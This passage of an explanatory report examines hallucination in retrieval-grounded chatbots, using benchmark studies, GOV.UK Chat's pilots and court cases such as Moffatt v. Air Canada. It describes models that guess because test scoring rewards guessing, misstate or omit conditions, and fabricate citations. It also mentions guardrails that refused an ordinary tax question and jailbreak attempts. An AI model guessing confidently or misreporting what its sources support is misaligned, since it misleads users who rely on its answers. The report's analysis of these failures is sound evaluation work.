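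The first cause is the model's initial training on large amounts of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Their main example is birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The number of days a particular company takes to pay a refund is a similar fact. A model that has read thousands of refund policies can produce a typical figure, but it cannot work out this insurer's figure from the others.

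Later training is supposed to correct such errors, but developers judge their models largely by tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these tests, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

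*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose the chance that Premium customers get a full refund is 40%. Under exam scoring, promising the refund earns 0.4 points on average, which beats admitting that the passages do not settle the question. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points and the same promise earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 9 = −5 points.

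Retrieval does not remove this incentive. Kalai and colleagues point out that exam scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. They show that guessing is the best strategy under such scoring, but they do not measure how much of the guessing in real chatbots results from this scoring.

### Why "use only the sources" is not a constraint

Telling the model to use only the sources can make guessing less likely but can't rule it out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) explains that, in general, a model that gives every possible text some probability will produce false text with some probability. The size of that probability is what matters in practice.

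Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested 39 open models, counting a model as two if it was run with its reasoning mode both on and off. They told each model to answer only from the supplied text, or to say "I don't know" if the text was not enough. They asked each question twice, once with the fact needed to answer it in the text and once without. By their count, 35 of the 39 models answered without support more often than they said "I don't know" when the text had the needed fact.

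One set of 1,000 questions is especially close to the insurer's case. Each answer required joining several facts, and the researchers had replaced one of those facts with something irrelevant. Gemma-4-31B still answered 39% of these questions. Qwen3.6-27B answered 41% with its reasoning mode off and 79% with it on. Averaged over all the question sets, turning reasoning on increased unsupported answers in ten of the twelve models tested both ways. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tendency to answer may come partly from training that rewards correct answers and treats even a justified "I don't know" as wrong. That would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument, though the comparison does not prove it.

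All the models sometimes gave the correct answer even when the text no longer contained it, which suggests that they used stored knowledge despite the instruction. In most model families, the larger models did this more often. A user may welcome a correct answer from memory, but someone who wants only approved content can no longer control where the answers come from.

Zhang and colleagues also trained small models with rewards for answering when the text was sufficient and abstaining when it was not. After training on matched pairs, Llama-3.1-8B answered 18% of the questions for which the text lacked a necessary fact, down from 57%. But it also abstained on 11% of the questions for which the text was sufficient, up from 6.5%.

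The choice of training examples mattered a great deal. In one variant, all the answerable examples were simple questions and all the unanswerable ones required several facts. The model abstained on 96% of the answerable questions that required several facts, apparently because it had learned to recognise the type of question rather than whether the evidence was there. An insurer that trained its own model to abstain could have the same problem if, for example, all its unanswerable examples were about Premium.

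### What changing the instruction does

Two experiments from 2026 compare a strict instruction with a looser one. In the first, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, split questions into facets, meaning small sub-questions that each ask for one fact. They used 1,500 medical questions, which gave 11,007 facets, and 3,000 questions about Wikipedia articles from a test called HotpotQA, which gave 24,039. For each facet, a search returned five passages. Three older models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B) then answered in three modes:

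- **Strict:** use only the evidence, and reply that there is no answer if the evidence does not clearly support one.
- **Soft:** use the evidence and general knowledge.
- **Model only:** answer without any passages.

Elchafei and colleagues compared the three answers to determine what had happened to the evidence. The evidence had helped if the model failed alone but succeeded in strict mode, as it did for 38% of the facets in both sets. They classed the evidence as "overridden" if the search had found relevant passages and strict mode failed, but the soft or model-only answer succeeded. This meant that the model had used stored knowledge instead of the evidence. This category covered 28.4% of the medical facets and 42.3% of the HotpotQA facets, while the category for searches that found nothing relevant covered only 7.0% and 5.8%. The researchers conclude that the main problem is how models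 use evidence, not whether the search finds it.

The method does not fully support that conclusion. In the paper's worked example, the question is which Oklahoma player took part in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game. The best passage had a high similarity score, so the evidence counted as relevant. In strict mode the model replied that there was no answer, and in the other modes it named the right player from memory. But a passage with a high similarity score may not contain the answer. If the passages did not name the player, the strict reply was correct and the model had not ignored any evidence.

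The differences between the models support the same conclusion. All three used the same search method, yet the share of medical facets with no relevant evidence was 20.6% for Gemini and 0.2% for GPT-4o mini. If this share accurately measured the search, it would be similar for both. Some of the "overridden" cases are therefore probably cases of missing evidence, and the 28.4% and 42.3% are better read as upper estimates.

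In the second experiment, RAG-Stress, Zhou and colleagues avoided this difficulty by planting the evidence themselves, editing one assertion to support a wrong answer. They tested 15 systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, on three sets of general questions. In every comparison, systems gave the planted answer more often when strictly instructed to treat the documents as the primary source than when given a looser instruction. The average increase was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the question set. On trivia questions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the planted answer about 16% of the time under the strict instruction and 6% under the looser one.

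The result held for medical exam questions in English and Chinese and for two rewordings of each instruction. Human reviewers checked 1,000 of the edited passages and found that 88% met every criterion. On average, the systems adopted the false statement most often when it came at the end of its passage. The rates were highest on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, possibly because a false fact early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a wrong but coherent answer. Zhou and colleagues did not isolate this effect.

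The strict instruction did not make up for this harm by correcting more mistakes. In a separate check on 500 trivia questions with two small models, it increased harmful replacements by 14.0 and 9.7 points, with no clear gain on questions the models had initially got wrong. Trivia favours stored knowledge, but a model knows little about one insurer's refund terms, so the insurer would still be wise to choose the strict wording. The chatbot will then probably repeat some of the mistakes in the insurer's documents.

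Neither experiment tests the insurer's error directly. Elchafei and colleagues scored answers to one small question at a time. Zhou and colleagues planted a single false statement, but in the insurer's case P1, P2 and P3 are all correct.

### Joins that users need

Many useful answers also combine passages. One question in the HotpotQA dataset is about the nationality of the director of the film *Masked and Anonymous*. One article names the director, Larry Charles, and another includes where he comes from, so a system limited to one passage at a time could not answer.

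On questions of this type, the answers that GPT-4o mini gave in the study by Elchafei and colleagues scored 0.375 without documents, 0.483 in strict mode and 0.655 in soft mode. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. It gives zero for declining to answer, however justified, so it makes the strict mode look worse than it may be. But the gain from 0.375 to 0.655 does not depend on this, because the model was free to answer in both of those modes. (The soft mode was not better everywhere. About 30% of questions got a worse answer in it than in strict mode.)

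The insurer also needs its chatbot to join passages, because a Standard customer's refund depends on both P1 and P3. If the insurer stopped the chatbot from joining any passages, it would prevent the false Premium refund, but the chatbot would again leave out the exception.

The good and bad joins differ in what connects the passages. Both film articles are about Larry Charles, and P3 applies to every refund, including the one in P1. P1 and P2 are both about cancelling, but they apply to different customers. A simple rule that joins two passages only if they name the same thing would block the false refund claim. But it would allow the claim about Harbour Garage, where two businesses have the same name, and it would block the correct join of P1 and P3, because P3 does not mention the Standard plan.

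## How often answers go beyond their sources

Published error rates for language models answering from sources range from about 3% to 75%. Most of this spread comes from differences in the tests' tasks, judges and definitions of an error, so a low rate on one test does not guarantee a low rate on another.

### Summaries of a single text

The best-known ranking comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Vectara gives every model the same articles and asks for a short summary of each. No search is involved, so the test covers only whether a model keeps to the text it is given when writing.

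In late 2025 Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles, on which the leading models had become hard to tell apart, with more than 7,700 new ones. The new articles cover subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport, and are up to 32,000 tokens long. About half are simple, such as a first-person feature on panic attacks, and the rest are complex, such as a chip manual explaining which pins set a device's boot order.

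The prompt requires the model to use only the information in the passage, infer nothing and ignore its own knowledge. The summary may be at most a fifth as long as the original. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. A model may decline to summarise a text that is unreadable or insufficient. Refusals do not count as errors, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing the difficult articles. To expose this, Vectara publishes how often each model answers, and limited its list of the best 25 to models that answered at least 95% of the time.

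When the new ranking opened, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model that Google had just released, was at 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These models have since had successors, so the figures describe late 2025, not what an insurer would buy today. Rates were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rose with article length.

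Vectara doesn't explain why a cheap model beat the strongest ones, but its prompt forbids inference, and a model built for reasoning may draw conclusions anyway, some of which could be correct. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, too, switching on a model's reasoning mode usually led to more unsupported answers.

Vectara's commercial interest in the subject doesn't make its figures wrong, but outsiders can't repeat the test because the articles are not public and the detector is Vectara's own product. If the detector tends to miss a certain kind of error, every model's reported error rate will be too low, and the ranking won't show it.

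Vectara also publishes a ranking that uses a different judge, FaithJudge, a language model that is given examples of answers in which people have marked the errors before it judges a new answer. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists error rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 15.85% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 16.05%.

Those overall rates combine four tasks from two older datasets. RAGTruth contains nearly 18,000 answers by models from 2023, in which annotators marked the individual words that the source did not support. The models summarised texts, answered questions from passages and turned structured data into prose. FaithBench contains summaries by ten models, labelled mostly by specialists in hallucination detection. It uses summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, on the view that machines can easily catch obvious errors.

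This choice has a large effect on the rates. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, has a copy of the FaithJudge ranking from October 2025 that lists the tasks separately. With the same judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 6.26% overall and 19.44% on the FaithBench part, where the material was harder.

### Long documents and the open web

Google's FACTS Grounding test also supplies a document, but the tasks go beyond summarising. An answer passes only if it addresses the request and the document supports everything in it. GPT-5 passed 69.6% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%, according to *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an article from Hacks/Hackers, a network of journalists and technologists. The 30% to 38% of answers that failed include some that kept to the document but didn't address the request, so the failure rate is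 not a hallucination rate.

The same article gives the models' scores on factual questions answered from memory. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right and GPT-5 got 55.8%, but they scored almost the same when answering from the documents. The comparison covers few models, but it weakly suggests that knowing more facts does not make a model better at keeping to a source.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, made the task harder by asking for detailed answers with citations over several turns of conversation. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Some of the models tested could search the web, which makes them similar to a RAG chatbot, except that their collection is enormous and nobody has approved it.

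The researchers used 100 opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, and took up to five claims from every answer. An automatic judge looked up each cited source and read its full text. A claim counted as an error if the source did not exist, was wrongly identified or did not support the claim. Checking only that a source exists would miss some of these errors. For example, one model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and stated that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge, but according to the paper, the answers must not change over time.

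With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error rate of 30.2%, down from 60.0% without it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had 38.2%, down from 53.8%. These averages mix two measures. In programming, Fan and colleagues counted whole answers that contained an invented package, function or installation command, while in the other three fields they counted individual claims. Excluding programming, the error rates with search are 30.6% for Claude and 45.7% for GPT, so the gap between the models roughly doubles.

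The results for research questions show what search fixed and what it left. Some claims failed in both ways.

| Model | Source missing or wrongly identified | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

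Search removed most of the false references. The remaining errors were mainly claims attributed to a real source that does not contain them, partly because many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they had found. That cause would not affect the insurer's chatbot, since its prompt contains the full wording of each passage. But the false refund promise is the same kind of error, and it could easily appear with a link to P2.

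Search helped much less with law. Claude's rate fell from 44.8% to 33.0%, while GPT's rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%. Of the 250 legal questions, 200 came from an earlier Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues. That study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), tested commercial legal research tools and found errors in up to a third of answers. Magesh and colleagues counted answers, while Fan and colleagues counted claims, of which one answer may contain many, so the similar figures don't show whether anything has improved since then.

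Errors also became more common as conversations went on, except in programming, where the questions tended to get narrower. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own mistakes, since each new prompt includes everything written so far. If a customer read the false refund promise and then asked how long the payment takes, the chatbot's prompt would contain that promise alongside the approved passages.

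More reasoning had mixed effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three levels tested. It made more claims at high effort, which increased the judged sample from 1,184 claims to 1,454. The number of wrong claims in the sample therefore rose from about 547 to about 651, even though the error rate fell slightly.

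Rates this high come partly from the choice of questions. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, and GPT-5 models had error rates of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented subjects, even without search. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately looked for details that few web pages repeat. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models declined to answer more often when asked about nonexistent artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items appear in the training text just enough to make a guess worthwhile.

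### Summaries of several documents

None of these tests focuses on joining sources. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) comes closer, because it tested models on summarising several documents together. The documents were 500 news articles and 500 conversations, such as medical appointments and debates, averaging about 750 words. Other researchers had generated them from lists of separate points, so Belem and colleagues knew which points each one contained.

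The researchers formed groups of two, three, four, five and ten documents, and asked five models, all now old, to list what each group said about a particular subtopic. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B. GPT-4o mini then compared each listed item with the known points on the subtopic, and an item that matched none of them counted as a hallucination. Depending on the model and the number of documents, the average hallucination rate was between 20% and 45% for news and between 52% and 75% for conversations.

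Adding documents had little effect on these rates. Between two documents and ten, they changed by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models and by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But the models left out more of the relevant points as the number of documents grew. This is a concern for the insurer because P3 could be among the points left out.

The number of documents mattered more when the models were asked about subtopics that the documents did not discuss. Belem and colleagues instructed the models to reply in these cases that there were no insights, but GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79.35% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. The models abstained less often as the number of documents grew, and the decline was steepest for conversations. Llama 3.1 70B did best, abstaining in 71.08% of the news cases. The Premium customer's question about a refund is also one that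 the documents do not cover.

The 75% rate that Belem and colleagues found includes errors other than false statements. They examined more than 700 items by hand, all from summaries of two documents, and sorted the errors into four categories. The most common were items too general or too detailed to be useful, and items that ignored the instructions, for example by straying from the subtopic or repeating an earlier point. In the news summaries, distorted details made up between 9% and 37% of a model's errors, and fabrications between 0% and 9%. An item could belong to more than one category. An off-topic item may repeat a document faithfully, in which case it is grounded in the ordinary sense and counts as a hallucination only under this study's rules.

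This scheme has no separate category for false combinations. Some would count as distorted details, which include one person's opinion presented as a general fact, and others as fabrications. The automatic scoring is also unreliable for combinations in particular. Belem and colleagues examined items that the scorer, GPT-4o mini, had wrongly marked as hallucinations and found that most of them merged two broad ideas from the documents.

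The opposite mistake is also possible, because Belem and colleagues counted a partial match with a known point as correct. The insurer's false refund promise partly matches P2, so their method could have counted it as correct.

This study and the rankings above all count recombination errors only together with invented facts, wrong citations or useless additions, so the insurer cannot use their figures to estimate how often its chatbot will attach one plan's benefit to another. Measuring that would require checking whether all the parts of each false statement occur somewhere in the passages, which is more work than marking the statement as unsupported.

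### Why the figures disagree

Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. Vectara judges whole summaries and Fan and colleagues mostly judge single claims. If every claim in an answer has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If Gemini 3 Pro's summaries contain ten claims each, its rate of 13.6% per summary corresponds to about 1.5% per claim. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 30.6% per claim is about twenty times that, although the published figures differ only by a factor of about two. At Claude's rate, an answer with five claims has an 84% chance of containing an error. These conversions are rough because they treat errors as independent, and real errors tend to cluster. The same arithmetic may explain why longer articles go with higher rates in Vectara's ranking. Vectara allows longer summaries for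 longer articles, and a longer summary has more claims that can be wrong.

A larger part of the disagreement is about what should count as an error. The table applies three rules to four things the insurer's chatbot might write. Under the last rule, the expected points are P1, P2 and P3, and a partial match is enough, as it was for Belem and colleagues.

| Statement | Error if the passages do not support it | Error only if the passages contradict it | Error if it matches no expected point |
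|---|---|---|---|
| "Premium customers may cancel at any time for a full refund" | Yes | Only if the judge notices the clash with P3 | No: it partly matches P2 |
| "You can cancel by phone" (true, but in no document) | Yes | No | Yes |
| "You bought Standard ten days ago and have made no claim, so you can still get a full refund" | Depends on whether the test allows inference | No | No: it partly matches P1 |
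| "There is a Standard plan and a Premium plan" | No | No | Yes |

A test that counts only contradictions can make a chatbot look much safer than it is. An answer written without any sources may contradict none of them because it covers things they don't mention. The strictest rule has the opposite drawback, because it treats a helpful remark about cancelling by phone the same as a false promise of money. FaithBench's annotators tried to avoid this by marking some additions as benign and others as questionable. Most rankings have to reduce such labels to a yes or no, so a model's rate depends on how they count the questionable cases.

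Belem and colleagues tried different ways of handling partial matches and found that the choice changed the results by less than 5% for news but by about 30% for conversations. They used the most lenient option, so a stricter one would have raised their already high figures for conversations.

People also disagree about individual cases. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The students agreed on whether the source supported the claim in 92.5% of cases, and the automatic judge matched their joint verdict in 87.9%. In Belem and colleagues' study, at least three of the four annotators chose the same error category for about 81% of the items all four examined.

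This disagreement is larger than many of the differences between models. Two readers who differ on 7.5% of claims cannot tell whether a model's true error rate is 3% or 6%, unless their disagreements cancel out. Vectara's ranking can still separate a model at 3.3% from one at 13.6%, because the same judge scores thousands of summaries by each. But a buyer who chooses a model for an advantage of one or two points is probably relying on the judge's scoring habits.

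### Asking the same question again

An average rate also doesn't show whether a chatbot that has answered a question correctly will do so next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measures this with 544 questions that people find easy. Many tests give a model several attempts at a question and count a success if at least one is right. This one also requires the model to be right on every attempt, both at the original question and at a set of closely related versions.

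The gap between the two standards widens quickly with more attempts. If a model has an independent chance *p* of being right each time, it is right at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and right every time with probability *p*ᵏ. Over five attempts, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 99.999% by the generous standard and 59% by the strict one.

The five best of the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every repeat and variant of a question correctly, they averaged 86%. These figures do not carry over directly to the insurer's chatbot, because the questions were based on ones that some model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The test also measured whether answers were correct, not whether a source supported them. But even some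 of the newest models available did not always repeat a correct answer to an easy question.

This affects how an insurer should test its chatbot before opening it to customers. Suppose the chatbot makes the false refund promise 5% of the time when a Premium customer asks about cancelling. A reviewer who asks once has a 95% chance of seeing an acceptable answer. To have a 95% chance of seeing the false promise at least once, the reviewer would have to ask 59 times, and that would test only one wording of the question. If 10,000 customers then asked the same question, about 500 would receive the false promise.

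## What happened in public services and in court

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, uses published government guidance to answer questions about tax, benefits, driving and other public services. Its developers have explained how it works and how it did in tests. Since its official launch in May 2026, tax specialists and consumer writers have tried it with their own questions. In several of the errors they found, the answer left out a condition.

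### A chatbot restricted to published guidance

The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first version of its chatbot in 2023 with a model from OpenAI. In a trial with 1,000 invited users, the answers were not accurate enough for a government site. A few presented false information as fact, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions, according to the service's write-up, *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The chatbot now uses Anthropic's Claude models.

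In October 2025 DSIT, the department that includes the Government Digital Service, published a technical record of the system. The collection then held about 100,000 web pages, which software had split into roughly 700,000 passages. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the software splits pages at their headings and gives the model each passage with the headings above it. The search favours current and authoritative pages, and the prompt tells the model to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. The collection leaves out the manuals of HMRC, the tax authority, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot*, so it may not contain answers to detailed tax questions.

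Before the model writes, one guardrail blocks inappropriate questions, and a simple filter rejects any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number. After it writes, another language model reads the answer and withholds it if it gives advice or falls short in language, tone or quality. In describing this check, DSIT does not mention comparing the answer with the retrieved passages, although "quality" might cover that. The developers do measure groundedness when they evaluate the system, but a live check for advice and tone alone would let through the insurer's false refund promise, because it is polite and gives no advice.

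The guardrails can also block answers that people need. A writer for the consumer organisation Which? repeatedly asked Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate but got no answer, even after rewording the question. On the third attempt, Chat displayed a message that the response had not met the content guidelines, because it might be unclear or misleading or might amount to professional advice.

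### What the 90% figure measures

The Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat in two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 in a phone app. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90% at the latest. The developers credit both their own changes and better underlying models.

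Subject experts and automated tools score the answers. They count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for content on GOV.UK. The inaccurate answers often dealt with only some parts of a question. This measure is stricter than a test of groundedness because it penalises omissions. If the insurer's chatbot quoted P1 to a Standard customer and left out P3, the answer would be fully grounded, but assessors could still mark it as inaccurate under this measure.

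The 10% of inaccurate answers were therefore not all inventions, and many may have been correct but incomplete. A missing exception can still harm a customer as much as an invented benefit, and the published figure does not separate answers missing a web link from those missing an income limit.

Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only those answers, about 79% of the questions within its scope get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

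Between a quiet release in March 2026 and the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people asked Chat over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports the same performance as in the recent pilot. At the pilot's error rate, Chat could have given up to 1,500 inaccurate answers in seven weeks, though some questions will have been outside its scope.

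The pilots produced another figure that is easy to misread. Users made 508 attempts to "jailbreak" Chat, meaning to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and the guardrails stopped all of them. This says nothing about errors on ordinary questions, because a parent who asks about childcare is not trying to trick anyone, and an incomplete answer about childcare is not the kind of output those guardrails look for. (Even for jailbreaks, a run of tests without a failure does not prove that the next attempt will fail.)

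The two kinds of safety have nevertheless become mixed up in public debate. In February 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked how effective Chat was at providing accurate information. The minister's written reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described the testing in general terms and said that every attempt to get round the system's safeguards had failed, but it gave no accuracy figure.

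### The childcare answer and later tests

When Chat launched, *The Times* reported criticism from Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* recounts one exchange from that report. Chat was asked what would happen to a parent's eligibility for tax-free childcare, a government subsidy, if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. It reportedly replied that the parent would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level.

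The scheme does have an upper limit. A parent loses the subsidy if their expected "adjusted net income" for the year is over £100,000, and salary is only one part of that income. An income of exactly £100,000 is within the limit, so the conclusion may have been correct, but even a little bank interest could have put this parent over it. A useful answer would have included the limit and a question about other income. The published accounts do not include the passages that Chat retrieved, so it is unclear whether the limit was missing from the prompt or the model left it out of its answer.

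*GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) reports that Neidle also criticised an answer about capital gains tax. DSIT disputed the criticism and told National Technology News that Chat had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). The childcare answer left out the condition that decides the case, so DSIT's defence holds there only if an answer can be appropriate without it.

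Independent tests soon found similar problems. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British charity initiative, asked Chat common tax questions. The group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that Chat gave a full and useful answer about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return, but also said that giving a house to a sister would not incur capital gains tax. Tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the increase in value.

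A third question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 would have to repay their winter fuel payment. Chat replied that they would not. Repayment applies above £35,000 of total taxable income, so the reply is correct only for someone with less than about £2,000 of other taxable income. Later in the reply, Chat suggested checking the threshold, but a reader who stopped at the first line would have missed that. LITRG's results suggested that Chat was less than 90% accurate on tax, though its sample was much smaller than the government's and covered no other subject.

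The Which? test shows how much an answer can depend on the question. When the writer asked about tax on rental income, Chat correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free. It did not mention that landlords must choose between this allowance and deducting their actual expenses, or that new digital reporting rules had applied since April 2026 to landlords earning more than £50,000. When the writer asked directly about the digital rules, Chat gave the thresholds and dates in detail. The information was in the collection, but the user had to know about the rules to ask for it. The insurer's customer has the same problem with P3.

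In September 2026, the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov to help people find federal information. The chatbot contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including his claim to have won the 2020 election, and then stopped addressing certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It continued to debunk other claims after the change. An organisation that restricts its chatbot to approved positions may suppress true statements and still fail to block every unapproved one.

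### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake concerns an Air Canada refund. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver at the reduced bereavement rate. According to the website's chatbot, a customer who needed to travel immediately, or who had "already travelled", could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket date. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for a partial refund six days after the death.

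The chatbot's words "bereavement fares" linked to a page on the same website. According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after the journey. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. The airline refused the refund.

The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss.

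Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on that website.

The link to the bereavement page did not help Air Canada either, because the airline could not explain why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline also referred to its contract terms but did not supply them, so that defence failed. It had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was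 damages and the rest interest and fees.

The decision does not establish that the chatbot's error was an AI hallucination, although writers often cite it as one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The chatbot may have chosen from scripted replies, as many companies' chatbots still did at the time of the exchange, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The airline's promise to "update" the chatbot would also fit a stored text, but neither clue is conclusive. The ruling is therefore evidence about who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes, but it can't be used to estimate how often retrieval-grounded systems make them.

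The technology made no difference to liability. By the same reasoning, the insurer would be responsible for its chatbot's promise of a full refund to a Premium customer, even if the chatbot had linked to P2. But a small-claims ruling has limited authority elsewhere. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, by the lawyers Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), considers the ruling's reasoning persuasive for South Africa but notes that the ruling does not bind courts there and that no reported South African case has yet tested the question.

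### Search assistants that merge identities

Several lawsuits concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's search engine generates from web pages and shows above its results. AI Overviews work much like a retrieval-grounded chatbot, except that nobody has approved the sources. People and companies allege that the summaries attributed one party's misconduct to another, the same kind of error as attributing the Standard plan's refund to the Premium plan.

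Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025, alleging that an AI overview falsely described it as a defendant in a lawsuit by the state's attorney general. That lawsuit was against several other solar companies, as Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) reports. According to the complaint, the overview cited numerous sources, but none contained the accusation. Wolf River also alleges that a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of the overview, and has put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million.

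No court has ruled on those allegations. Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a judge sent it back to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the claim as considerably stronger than some earlier claims like it, because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of lost business.

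The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google for 1.5 million dollars in February 2026, alleging that an overview had falsely said MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault and other offences and was on the national sex offender registry. According to The Canadian Press' *Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac files lawsuit against Google* (2026), MacIsaac has said that the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. If so, the articles could all have been correct, and the error came from linking them to the wrong person. MacIsaac ended the lawsuit on 29 July 2026, so the court will not hear the allegation in this case. Neither side immediately commented when The Canadian Press (2026) asked.

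A regional court in Munich went further on 28 May 2026, holding Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews about two publishers (LG München I, 2026). The overviews had wrongly connected the publishers with other companies and with dubious practices. Among other things, the court's order forbids Google to state that one of the publishers lures customers into "subscription traps" or changes its name to avoid identification.

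Google could not rely on the legal protection that search engines and hosts have for other people's content, because the court regarded the overviews as Google's own content. The court's main reason was that the claims existed nowhere else. None of the pages linked beside the overviews connected the publishers with the other companies, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The court also noted that the overviews had their own structure and ended with recommendations to the reader. In this report's terms, Google was liable for novel statements, and the sources it had listed helped to prove that they were novel.

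Unlike the two North American cases, this one has produced a court finding, but in an interim injunction rather than a final judgment. Google announced an appeal. According to Security Management, the company told reporters that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews are accurate. That may well be true, but it is little help to a publisher whose customers read an inaccurate one.

### Rules that require approval before use

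Courts deal with a false statement after somebody has read it, but some regulators try to act earlier. FINRA, which regulates American brokers, requires a supervisor to approve their retail communications before use. A written message that reaches no more than 25 retail investors within 30 days counts as correspondence instead, which firms must supervise but don't have to approve in advance.

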